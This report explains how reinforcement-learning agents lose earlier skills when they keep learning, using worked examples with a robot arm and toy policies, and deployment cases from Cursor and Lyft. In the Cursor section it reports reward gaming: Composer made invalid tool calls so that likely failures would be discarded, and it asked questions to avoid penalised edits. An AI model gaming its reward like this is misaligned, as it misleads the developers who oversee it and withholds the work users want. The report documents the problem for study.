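# How reinforcement-learning agents lose learned skills and goals when they adapt to new obstacles

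## What happens when a trained agent meets something new?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. Engineers use the method for robots and game-playing programs, among other things. They usually train the agent and then freeze it before using it. Some agents keep learning during use, though, and such an agent may get past a new obstacle but become worse at things it used to do well. A large, fast loss of earlier ability caused by training on something else is called catastrophic forgetting.

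### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes as a snapshot of all the information the agent needs to make a decision. For a robot arm, the state might include the joint angles and the positions of nearby objects. The agent then takes an action, such as applying a torque to a motor or giving the command "close the gripper", and receives the next state and a number called the reward. Designers express the goal through the reward, which might be 1 when a cylinder reaches its mark and 0 otherwise. The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

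The policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, written as a function $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. For a toy problem, the policy can be a table with one row per state. A robot's camera produces too many different images for a table, so developers use a neural network, whose adjustable numbers, called weights $\theta$, turn any state into action probabilities. The network produces an output even for a state it has never encountered, and that output is often sensible because similar states pass through the same weights. A trained arm can therefore pick up a cylinder two centimetres from the nearest training position. Because states share weights, an update made for one situation can also alter behaviour in another, which is called interference.

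Policy-gradient methods train such a network directly. The agent acts for a while, the training program notes the return $G$ that followed each action, and then it nudges the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s, \theta)$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make action $a$ more probable in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. A positive return moves the weights in that direction, and a negative return moves them the opposite way. Suppose an arm can push or pull, its policy has a single weight (the log-odds of pulling), and it pulls with probability 0.10. We set $\alpha = 1$, which is far too large for real use but makes the effect visible. If the arm pulls and gets a return of 1, one update raises the probability of pulling to about 0.21. A return of −1 would instead lower it to about 0.04.

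In the full gradient, as Santana sets it out, each state counts in proportion to how often the current policy visits it, so a state that the agent has stopped visiting contributes nothing.

This kind of learning is on-policy, meaning that the agent learns only from what its current policy has just done, and the training program discards that experience after the update. Other agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the buffer is kept from one update to the next, the learner samples from it at random, and the oldest entries are dropped once it is full. If an arm spends a week in front of a shut drawer, on-policy learning gives it only shut drawers to learn from that week, while an arm with a replay buffer can also learn from older experience until newer entries replace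 it.

### The arm and the drawer

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that has learned to pick up objects and place them where they belong, but has never opened a drawer. Now the objects are in a closed drawer.

The arm may fail. It lowers its gripper to the usual spot and closes on nothing, or bumps against the drawer front, and does the same thing on the next attempt. Its weights have not changed, and the policy they encode has no useful response to drawers.

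The agent may instead pursue the wrong goal competently, again with its weights unchanged. If the cylinder was always the only loose object within reach during training, "move whatever is loose" would have earned the same reward as the intended goal, "move the cylinder". With the cylinder out of sight, the arm might then pick up a coffee cup and set it down, gently and accurately, on the cylinder's mark. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in new conditions.

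In the remaining case, the arm keeps learning. It tries different actions on the drawer, some earn reward, and the updates accumulate until it can pull the drawer open. Then it reaches in for the cylinder and fumbles. Wołczyk and colleagues ran this case in simulation. Their model quickly lost its ability to handle objects, before it had even learned to open the drawer, and struggled to regain it. They call this a state coverage gap. While the agent learns to handle early situations that it is bad at (the shut drawer), it forgets how to handle later ones that it was good at (the cylinder inside). When they added training techniques meant to preserve old behaviour, the arm still learned to open the drawer and lost less of its earlier ability, so learning to pull did not require forgetting how to grasp.

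An observer who sees only a dropped cylinder can't tell whether the arm failed because the drawer was unfamiliar or because further learning had altered its policy. In principle, putting the cylinder back on the table would distinguish the two. An arm with fixed weights will pick it up as well as it ever did, because its policy hasn't changed and the situation is familiar again. An arm that learned to reach into the drawer may fail even on the table, and then someone has to restore the old weights or retrain the skill.

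The rest of this report covers that last kind of failure, in which an agent loses a skill or an aim through its own later learning. The base policy is the agent's policy before that learning. The further training is meant to change how the arm behaves in front of a drawer. If it also changes how the arm behaves at an open table, where nobody wanted a change, the unwanted change is called policy drift.

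One failure can lead to another, which is probably one reason people confuse them. If a robot arm with learning switched off keeps bumping into a drawer, its operator has a reason to switch learning on, and drift can then begin.

### Changes in what the agent senses and in how the world responds

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it now meets. A situation that training covered rarely or never is off-distribution. A novelty is a change in the environment that appears after training, such as a new obstacle. These terms cover very different events, which *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) sorts by the part of the agent's world that has changed.

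In a sensory anomaly, the agent's observations change while the environment works as before. Dust on a camera lens, for example, produces systematic errors and not just random misreadings. In a semantic anomaly, the environment responds differently to the agent's actions. Formally, the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, changes. Altered gravity is the standard laboratory case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives two examples from driving: an agent trained by day and then used at night faces a sensory anomaly, and one whose tyres' grip on the road has changed faces a semantic anomaly.

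The distinction affects how much of its old policy an agent should keep as it continues to learn. If the lens is dirty, the old way of gripping a cylinder still works, and the agent only needs to recognise the cylinder again. If gravity has doubled, some of what the agent learned is now wrong. Its old grip may be too weak, for example, and it would do badly if it kept all its old behaviour.

The drawer doesn't fit neatly into either category. The observations have changed because the drawer front is new. The results of the arm's actions have also changed compared with training, since a downward reach that used to end at a cylinder now ends at a wooden panel. But the cylinder weighs the same, and once the drawer is open the old grip still works. Almost everything the arm learned about picking and placing still holds, so losing any of that skill has no benefit.

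### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To talk about drift with any precision one needs a measure of the distance between the old policy and the new one. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same set of actions:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Take $P$ to be the base policy's choice of actions in some state and $Q$ the choice after further learning. With the gripper around a cylinder on the table, say, the base policy closes with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. After the arm's time at the drawer the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Then

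$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

or about 0.23 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For a sense of scale: no change at all gives 0, a slip from 0.9 to 0.85 gives about 0.01, and a complete reversal to 0.1 and 0.9 gives about 1.76.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Putting the new policy first in the formula gives 0.31 instead of 0.23, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing the order.

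The formula also covers only one state at a time, so a figure for a whole policy has to be an average over a set of states, and the choice of states can determine the result. The average divergence should be large over views of a shut drawer, because the arm was supposed to change its behavior there. A large average over views of cylinders on open tables would indicate drift, since the divergence there should be close to zero.

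The size of the shift, 0.23 nats per step, also doesn't measure how much damage the change has done. If a job needs the arm to choose "close" at ten steps in a row, and the choices are independent, the base policy succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. The changed policy succeeds with probability $0.6^{10}$, about 0.6%, so the skill is almost gone. In a job where the arm can safely wait a moment before closing, the same shift might do no harm.

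### Where the idea of catastrophic forgetting comes from

McCloskey and Cohen described this effect in 1989, before modern reinforcement learning, using small neural networks as models of human memory. They trained a network on 17 single-digit additions involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on 17 additions involving the number two. After a single round of practice on the second set, the network could no longer properly answer the additions involving one. It even got worse at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets.

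McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment imitated a 1959 study of human memory by Barnes and Underwood, in which people learned a list of paired items and then a second list that paired the same cues with new items. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still got about half of the first list right, while the network got almost none of it right. The network could learn both lists when it practised them together, so it had enough capacity for all the pairs, and the forgetting came from learning the lists one after the other. They tried more hidden units, different learning rates, extra practice on the first list and freezing some of the connections, but none of these reduced the forgetting enough.

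Ratcliff found the same forgetting in 1990 in models of recognition memory, in both large and small networks. His networks also got worse at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more, whereas people get better at it. By the time of French's 1999 review, the main suspected cause was overlap. A network of this kind stores each thing it learns across many of the same weights, so new learning changes the weights that earlier learning depends on.

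A lookup table doesn't have this problem, because changing one row leaves every other row alone. An arm controlled by a table could keep learning about drawers without forgetting how to pick up a cylinder, but it couldn't pick up a cylinder from any position missing from the table. A network can generalise because it shares weights across situations, but that sharing also means new training can damage its old skills. Researchers call this tension the stability–plasticity dilemma, because a learner has to be plastic enough to take in new things and stable enough to keep the old ones. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trace the dilemma to Carpenter and Grossberg (1987) and treat it as the central difficulty for any network that learns from a changing stream of data.

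Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of an agent that drives a taxi, where traffic differs between the morning rush, lunchtime and evening. If the agent adapts greedily to current traffic, it makes a long series of updates in the morning without accounting for how they affect its driving that evening. They propose that the agent instead weigh each kind of traffic by its share of the agent's expected future. This rule works well for a taxi because its days repeat, but it is harder to apply when the future is unknown.

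They also doubt that an agent must keep everything it has learned. Someone who played tennis as a child and never since will probably play badly now, and that is hardly a defect. But the arm at the drawer needs its old grip to finish the new job, so losing that grip is a problem.

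## Why do some agents keep learning after release?

If an operator freezes a robot arm's weights, further learning can't erase its ability to grip a cylinder, but the arm also can't learn to open a drawer. Most developers accept this limit and freeze the weights. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, used a fixed policy, as did the agents that steered stratospheric balloons and controlled the plasma in experimental fusion reactors. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this practice "train-then-fix" and argue that many developers should abandon it.

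Some agents keep learning because the world changes after release. An agent's own actions can change it. For example, a recommender that keeps showing someone the same kind of content shapes what that person will want next. Outside events also change it, sometimes in cycles, like the seasons, and sometimes permanently, as when a robot's joint wears out. People may alter the goal, for example when a new safety rule changes what counts as good behaviour. Some situations are also new to the agent because no finite training phase covers everything. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets roadworks.

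The kind of change affects how much old behaviour is worth keeping, as it did with the dirty lens and the doubled gravity. What an agent learned last winter will be useful again next winter, but the exact forces that suited a joint before it wore down won't be.

### The argument for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to what they call measurable deployment. The agent must still receive a trustworthy reward after release, and its world must be too complex for it to find or represent an optimal policy with its network, data and computing time. The claim doesn't cover a checkers program that has solved the game, since more learning can't improve its win rate.

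The argument for continued learning depends on whether training can bring the agent's network to a policy that is optimal in every situation the agent will ever meet. If it can, the agent should find that policy and stop learning. If it can't, any policy the developers freeze will leave room for improvement, and the rewards the agent receives after release give evidence about where. The best agent therefore keeps searching. Freezing the policy means setting the step size $\alpha$ in the weight update to zero, and Behdin and colleagues want it to stay above zero.

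Under a 2023 definition by Abel and colleagues, a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents never stop learning. This is a claim about the best available learner, so it doesn't imply that a particular learner, with its own tendency to forget, will do better than a frozen copy of itself. Behdin and colleagues, who use this definition, treat catastrophic forgetting as a difficulty with certain solutions and not as part of the problem. That distinction is fair, but an operator who releases a neural network faces both the problem and the forgetting.

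A simulated pendulum whose hinge slowly rusts illustrates the benefit of continued learning. The agent has to swing a rod upright and hold it there while friction grows over 250,000 steps. A copy of its policy was saved every 30,000 steps and run without further updates. With no rust, the later frozen copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. With rust, the frozen copies got worse because they had never learned to push hard enough, while the learning agent stayed close to its best performance. The same trend appeared over 30 runs.

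Forgetting was unlikely to cause problems in this test. The agent used a linear function over small tiles of the state space, which is much closer to a lookup table than to a deep network, so an update in one region didn't change the values in distant regions. The rust was also permanent, so the agent never again needed the gentler control it had learned before.

### Cursor's coding models

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025), a company post, describes how Cursor trains the model behind Tab on users' reactions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

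In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Training on this reward teaches the model to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

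The training is on-policy, so after each update the company has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions before it can train again. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous Tab model, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. Behdin and colleagues cite these figures as an example of what agents gain when they never stop learning. But the comparison is with an older model, and the post includes no test against a frozen copy of the new one, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from continued learning and how much from a better training method.

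In March 2026 Cursor reported using a similar approach for Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) from live use, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and runs a set of tests before release. In live comparisons, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

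Cursor also reports two problems, one of which involved Composer's calls to tools, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the chance of success is 20%, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

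The other problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing started to fall. Asking is sometimes appropriate, so each conversation may have looked fine on its own. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward. The flaw in the reward was enough to cause policy drift in a released product, even without interference between skills.

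### Lyft's driver matching

Lyft, the ride-hailing company, uses live learning to decide which driver should pick up which passenger. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe a system that estimates $V(s)$, the amount an available driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. After each trip, Lyft adjusts the estimate:

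$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma^{d} V(s') - V(s)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the fare, $s'$ is the driver's situation at the destination, $d$ is the length of the trip and $\gamma$ discounts later earnings. Suppose a driver in Oakland at 7 am has an estimated value of $225, takes a $45 fare to San Francisco and has a value of $200 on arrival. Ignoring the discount, the trip was worth $20 more than expected, and a step size of 0.05 raises the Oakland estimate to $226. Every few seconds, Lyft matches all waiting passengers and available drivers to maximise the total estimated gain. Each match also moves a driver across the city, so the system keeps changing the conditions it learns from.

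The estimated driver values changed in response to events. In Miami, they rose above the previous week's values on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and returned to similar levels some days later.

Lyft tested the new system by switching it on and off for a month across its markets. With it on, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, passengers cancelled 3% less often and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at over $30 million a year, and introduced the system everywhere in 2021. While the system was off during the test, Lyft used its older matching method rather than a frozen version of the learned values. The experiment therefore shows that matching with learned values worked better than the old method, but not how much of the gain came from updating the values live.

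Lyft also chose not to use a deep network, because Azagirre and colleagues considered it too opaque for such a critical component. Their system adds up stored values for zones, times of day and types of vehicle. A trip in Oakland changes the values for Oakland and has little effect elsewhere, so Lyft's success is little evidence that a neural network could learn live without losing old skills.

### The case for freezing

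A test of a frozen policy stays valid as long as conditions don't change. The test becomes less reliable after an update, because the updated policy may behave differently in situations the test covered. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a new version of Composer may be worse in unexpected ways, which is why they test each one. Lyft's driver values kept changing throughout its month of testing, so the results are evidence about the learning method under that month's conditions and don't establish how well the values in use a year later would work.

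Behdin and colleagues reply that freezing isn't safe either, because as the world changes, a fixed policy either gets worse or needs people to step in. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. They don't measure whether freezing or continued learning is riskier, and the answer probably depends on how fast conditions change and how much harm a mistake does. That harm can range from a second or two wasted on an assistant's unwanted suggestion to an object broken by a robot arm.

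Even a plentiful live reward may measure the wrong thing. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised its Copilot coding assistant for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. GitHub trained a separate model, which suggests the next edit, by reinforcement learning on unlabelled code samples, with rewards from a purpose-built grader instead of live users. Jackson and colleagues argue that live users are hard to fool because they are trying to get work done and will notice a model that cheats. This protects the company only if the users' annoyance affects the reward or a metric that somebody monitors.

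Some drawbacks affect other people in the organisation. Sébastien Martin, who worked on the Lyft system, says in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023) that the company gives up a lot of control. If the pricing team runs an experiment while the matching system is changing itself, the team will struggle to tell which one caused a result.

Live learning also puts old skills at risk, as the arm at the drawer showed.

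The dispute is partly about degree. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to learn after release, but object mainly that people usually decide when it happens. By that standard, Cursor's models are a mixed case, because their weights stay fixed for hours at a time and an engineered pipeline replaces them.

### How a fixed network can adapt

Developers can also prepare a network for change before release. In domain randomisation, they train a policy in many versions of a simulator, with different friction, masses or lighting, so that the real world will resemble something it has already met. If $\xi$ stands for one set of simulator conditions and $p(\xi)$ for the range the developers chose, training looks for weights that do well on average:

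$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\bigl[\,G(\pi_\theta, \xi)\,\bigr]$$

where $G$ is the policy's expected return under those conditions.

Suppose the simulated drawers look identical but need anywhere from 5 to 15 newtons to open. A policy that receives only the current image has to treat them all alike, so it may pull every drawer hard and jerk the light ones. A policy that also receives its recent history, written $\pi(a \mid s, h)$, can pull gently first and then harder if the drawer stays shut, because the failed pull is now part of its input. Khetarpal and colleagues describe how an apparent change in the world can be a fixed but hidden part of the state, which the agent has to infer.

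The arm has adapted to a stiff drawer without changing any of its weights. Its behaviour depends on its recent experience, but an operator can clear the history to restore exactly the policy that the developers tested.

The method works best within the range of conditions that training covered. A swollen drawer that needs 40 newtons to open gives the network a history unlike any it has seen, so it may not respond sensibly. If no simulated drawer had a latch, the network has had no reason to learn to look for one. Behdin and colleagues make the same point about training in simulation generally. They add that nobody yet knows whether a limited record of recent events is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which of its actions led to a reward. Language-model agents can also revise a longer-lasting memory, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback during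 use while their weights stay frozen.

### How common is learning in use?

There seems to be no count of deployed agents that keep learning, but the available descriptions suggest that they are a minority. In 2023 Azagirre and colleagues wrote that live reinforcement learning was mostly limited to games, simulations and fairly low-risk applications. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) reports that robotics developers still commonly train a policy in simulation and then transfer it to hardware, though some systems adapt during use. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), a study of Pinterest, explains that recommender systems usually combine their predictions using weights that engineers tune by hand and then leave fixed. Companies that do apply reinforcement learning to recommendations tend to explore a little, screen new policies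 on logged data and confirm the result in a live trial.

Several systems reported in 2026 learn from data collected after release. The assistant model in *InitGen* (2026) trains on recent windows of user feedback, so it can follow changes in behaviour without repeating all of its supervised training. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of robots that run the current policy and send back their experience for further training, including moments when a person stepped in to correct them. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes a cycle in which an agent learns during one deployment and researchers then use the collected data to prepare the next.

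The Cursor models and the robot fleet use neural networks, so they are more exposed to interference than Lyft's stored values. Jackson and colleagues say they check every new version of Composer for significant regressions, but they publish no figures on how well Composer keeps its older skills.

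## How does learning to pass an obstacle erase older skills?

When a robot arm learns to open a drawer, training adjusts the same weights the arm uses to grip a cylinder. The arm may forget how to grip, depending on how much the two situations overlap in those weights. It also depends on whether the arm keeps practicing the grip, which it doesn't do while stuck at a shut drawer.

### How an update in one situation changes behaviour in another

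Call the old situation A and the obstacle B. Let $z(s,\theta)$ be the log-odds of some action in state $s$, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. The gradient $\nabla z(s)$ lists how fast $z(s)$ changes as each weight changes. To make the action more or less likely at the obstacle, the training program moves the weights along the gradient there:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla z(B)$$

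A positive $\eta$ makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. For a small step, the change in any smooth function is roughly its gradient multiplied by the step (the first-order Taylor approximation), so in the old situation

$$z(A,\theta+\Delta\theta) - z(A,\theta) \approx \nabla z(A)\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla z(A)\cdot\nabla z(B)$$

At the obstacle itself the same step changes the log-odds by about $\eta\,\lVert\nabla z(B)\rVert^2$. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the change that spills over:

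$$\frac{\text{change at A}}{\text{change at B}} \approx \frac{\nabla z(A)\cdot\nabla z(B)}{\lVert\nabla z(B)\rVert^2}$$

The dot product on top multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If no weight affects both situations, the dot product is zero and the old behaviour doesn't change. This is always true of a lookup table. In *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning*, Bagus and Gepperth (2022) trained a simulated line-following robot with a lookup table and with a neural network. Each update changed one of the table's 297 entries, but all 48,613 of the network's weights.

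*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that agents need this spillover to generalise to new states. It becomes a problem when the network represents two situations similarly but they need different actions.

To take account of what each situation needs, researchers usually compare gradients of the loss $J$, a measure of error that training reduces. An update at the obstacle is then $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla J_B$, and the same approximation gives

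$$J_A(\theta') \approx J_A(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla J_A\cdot\nabla J_B$$

*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) defines interference as this last dot product. Training at the obstacle also reduces the error in the old situation if the product is positive, and increases it if the product is negative.

### A policy with two weights

Take a small robot that can go right or left. It has two inputs, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and two weights, and it goes right with probability

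$$\pi(\text{right}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}$$

The first input might measure how much the camera view resembles an open corridor, and the second how much it resembles a barrier. In the old situation, $x = (1, 0)$ and going right is correct. At the obstacle, $x = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the robot can get past only by going left. The weights start at $w = (3, 0)$, so the log-odds of going right are 3 in the old situation, which is a probability of 0.95. At the obstacle, the log-odds are 1.8, so the robot wrongly goes right with probability 0.86.

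The log-odds are $w\cdot x$, so their gradient with respect to $w$ is $x$. The overlap between the two situations is $1\times0.6 + 0\times0.8 = 0.6$. Because the obstacle's vector has length 1, the spillover ratio is also 0.6.

Suppose the robot happens to go left at the obstacle and gets a return of 1. With a step size of 1 (again far too large for real use), the policy-gradient update moves the weights to about $(2.49, -0.69)$. The probability of going left at the obstacle doubles, from 0.14 to 0.28. In the old situation, the probability of going right falls from 0.95 to 0.92, a change too small to notice.

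Training now continues only at the obstacle, until the robot goes left there with probability 0.95. The log-odds of right at the obstacle must fall from 1.8 to −2.94, a drop of 4.74. In the old situation, the log-odds of right fall 0.6 times as much, by 2.85, from 3 to 0.15. Suppose the old job needs five correct, independent choices in a row.

| Stage | Weights | Left at obstacle | Right in old situation | Five in a row |
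|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (3, 0) | 0.14 | 0.95 | 78% |
| Halfway | (1.92, −1.44) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 50% |
| After training | (0.15, −3.80) | 0.95 | 0.54 | 4.5% |
| Another solution | (3, −5.93) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 78% |

By the end, the robot succeeds only slightly more than half the time in a situation it had mastered, and it has nearly lost the ability to do the five-step job.

The last row shows that two weights are enough for both skills. With $w = (3, -5.93)$, the log-odds are 3 in the old situation and $1.8 - 4.74 = -2.94$ at the obstacle, as required. Training doesn't reach these weights because every update at the obstacle is a multiple of $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the weights move along a single line and meet the obstacle's target at $(0.15, -3.80)$. A smaller step size would only take more steps along the same line. Practice in the old situation would raise the first weight again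 each time it fell, and the robot could then reach weights that serve both skills. The loss therefore comes from what the robot practised and in what order.

### Predicting the loss before training

For some networks it is possible to calculate this damage in advance. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, derive a formula for the change in a network's outputs on old inputs once it has finished learning a new task:

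$$\Delta f_A = -K_{AB}\,(K_{BB}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,r_B$$

Here $K_{AB}$ holds the gradient overlaps between old and new inputs, $K_{BB}$ holds the overlaps among the new inputs, $r_B$ is how far the outputs on the new inputs are from their targets when training starts, and $\lambda$ is the strength of an optional penalty on moving the weights. In the two-weight example there is no penalty, $K_{AB} = 0.6$, $K_{BB} = 1$ and $r_B = 1.8-(-2.94) = 4.74$, so the formula gives $-2.85$, the drop found above.

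The formula is exact when the outputs are linear in the weights being trained, as in the example or in a large network with every layer frozen except the last. When every layer is learning, the formula is an approximation because the overlaps change as the weights move. In Hidekel and Raviv's tests on small image-recognition tasks, the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. They also found that one to six directions in the space of possible output changes accounted for 50 to 90% of the forgetting. But they tested supervised learning, where the network is given its examples. A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own, and both $r_B$ and the set of inputs shift as it learns.

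Estimates based on a single step can also underestimate the harm to a well-learned skill. In the example, let the robot's error in the old situation be $-\ln \pi(\text{right})$. For the first update, the dot product of the two loss gradients predicts a rise of 0.024, but the actual rise is 0.031. The robot was nearly certain in the old situation, so the loss gradient there started small and grew as the robot became less certain. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends measuring the change in error directly instead. This also takes less computation, because it needs only one forward pass through the network for each stored experience, while comparing gradients needs a backward pass too.

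### The agent's behaviour decides what it practises

In supervised learning, a developer can include examples of an old skill to help the network keep it, but an on-policy agent learns only from the experience its current behavior produces. Suppose an arm opens the drawer on one attempt in 200. Each attempt takes 50 steps at the drawer, and a successful one is followed by 50 steps of handling the cylinder. In 200 attempts, the arm collects 10,000 steps of experience at the drawer and 50 with the cylinder. Nearly every update comes from the drawer steps, and the few that come from the cylinder steps can't undo the spillover onto the older skill.

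Wołczyk and colleagues describe this by splitting the states of the new task into two groups. CLOSE states are easy to reach from the start, so the agent sees them constantly. The agent reaches FAR states only after it has learned something about the CLOSE ones. In the drawer task, the shut drawer is CLOSE and the cylinder inside is FAR. In a video game, CLOSE might be the first level and FAR everything after it. The mix of states the agent visits changes during training, even though the task stays the same, and at first the mix contains almost no FAR states.

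They distinguish two ways an agent can lose older skills. In a state coverage gap, the agent starts out good at FAR and bad at CLOSE, like the arm at the drawer.

In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent starts out fairly good on both CLOSE and FAR states, but it is a slightly faulty copy of a policy that would do well, perhaps because it learned by imitating an expert or because the reward has changed a little since its original training. Small errors add up over a long task. An expert that gets each of 50 steps right with probability 0.99 reaches the far part of the task 61% of the time, while a copy with a probability of 0.95 per step gets there about 8% of the time. The copy therefore practises mostly on CLOSE states, and as training corrects its small errors there, its behaviour on FAR states can get worse. In NetHack, a dungeon game, Wołczyk and colleagues' copy rarely left the first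 level.

The state coverage gap appears even in a policy simple enough to analyse by hand. In a test called AppleRetrieval, an agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple at distance $M$, then walks left to bring it home. Its single input $o$ is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back. The log-odds of it moving right are $w\cdot o + b$, where $w$ is a weight and $b$ is a constant bias. The agent starts with weights that already work for the walk home.

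The gradient of the log-odds is $(-c, 1)$ on the way out and $(c, 1)$ on the way back, so the overlap is $1 - c^2$. With $c = 0.5$, the spillover ratio is $0.75/1.25 = 0.6$, the same as for the two-weight robot. As $c$ gets smaller, the two phases look more alike and the policy depends more on the shared bias, so teaching the agent to go right on the way out pushes it more strongly to the right on the way home. In the experiments, a smaller $c$ caused more forgetting. A larger $M$ did too, because the agent reached the apple less often and so got less practice at walking back.

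### The two-state problem

An appendix to the same paper reduces both gaps to a problem with only two states and one adjustable number, $\theta$. The agent starts in $s_0$. On each step there it moves to $s_1$ with probability $\theta$ and otherwise stays. In $s_1$ it stays with probability $f_\theta$ and otherwise drops back to $s_0$. Moving to $s_1$ earns 1, and so does each step of staying there. Staying in $s_0$ earns $r_0$, and dropping back earns $r_1$. Let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be the expected returns from the two states, with a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$ per step. Each is the average, over the two possible moves, of the immediate reward plus the discounted return from wherever the agent lands:

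$$\begin{aligned} v_0 &= \theta\,(1+\gamma v_1) + (1-\theta)\,(r_0+\gamma v_0)\\ v_1 &= f_\theta\,(1+\gamma v_1) + (1-f_\theta)\,(r_1+\gamma v_0) \end{aligned}$$

Solving the pair gives $v_0$, the value from the start, for any $\theta$.

The best policy has $\theta = 1$ and $f_\theta = 1$. It goes to $s_1$ immediately, stays there, and has a value of 10. Interference occurs because $\theta$ controls behaviour in both states. Fine-tuning here means gradient ascent on $v_0$ with respect to $\theta$ until the gradient is zero.

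For the state coverage gap, $r_0 = 0$, $r_1 = -1$ and $f_\theta = 2\lvert\theta-0.5\rvert$. The base policy has $\theta = 0$. It always stays in $s_1$ if it starts there, but never goes there from $s_0$.

| $\theta$ (chance of moving to $s_1$) | $f_\theta$ (chance of staying there) | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.78 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 6.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

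As $\theta$ rises from zero, the agent starts to reach $s_1$ and collect some reward, but it also gets worse at staying there. At $\theta = 0.11$ the two effects balance and training stops, with less than a quarter of the available value. A much better policy exists at $\theta = 1$, but training can't reach it through small steps that each increase the value, because the value drops in between. If the updates had left the skill in $s_1$ unchanged, with $f_\theta$ fixed at 1, the value would keep rising from 0 to 10 and the agent would find the best policy.

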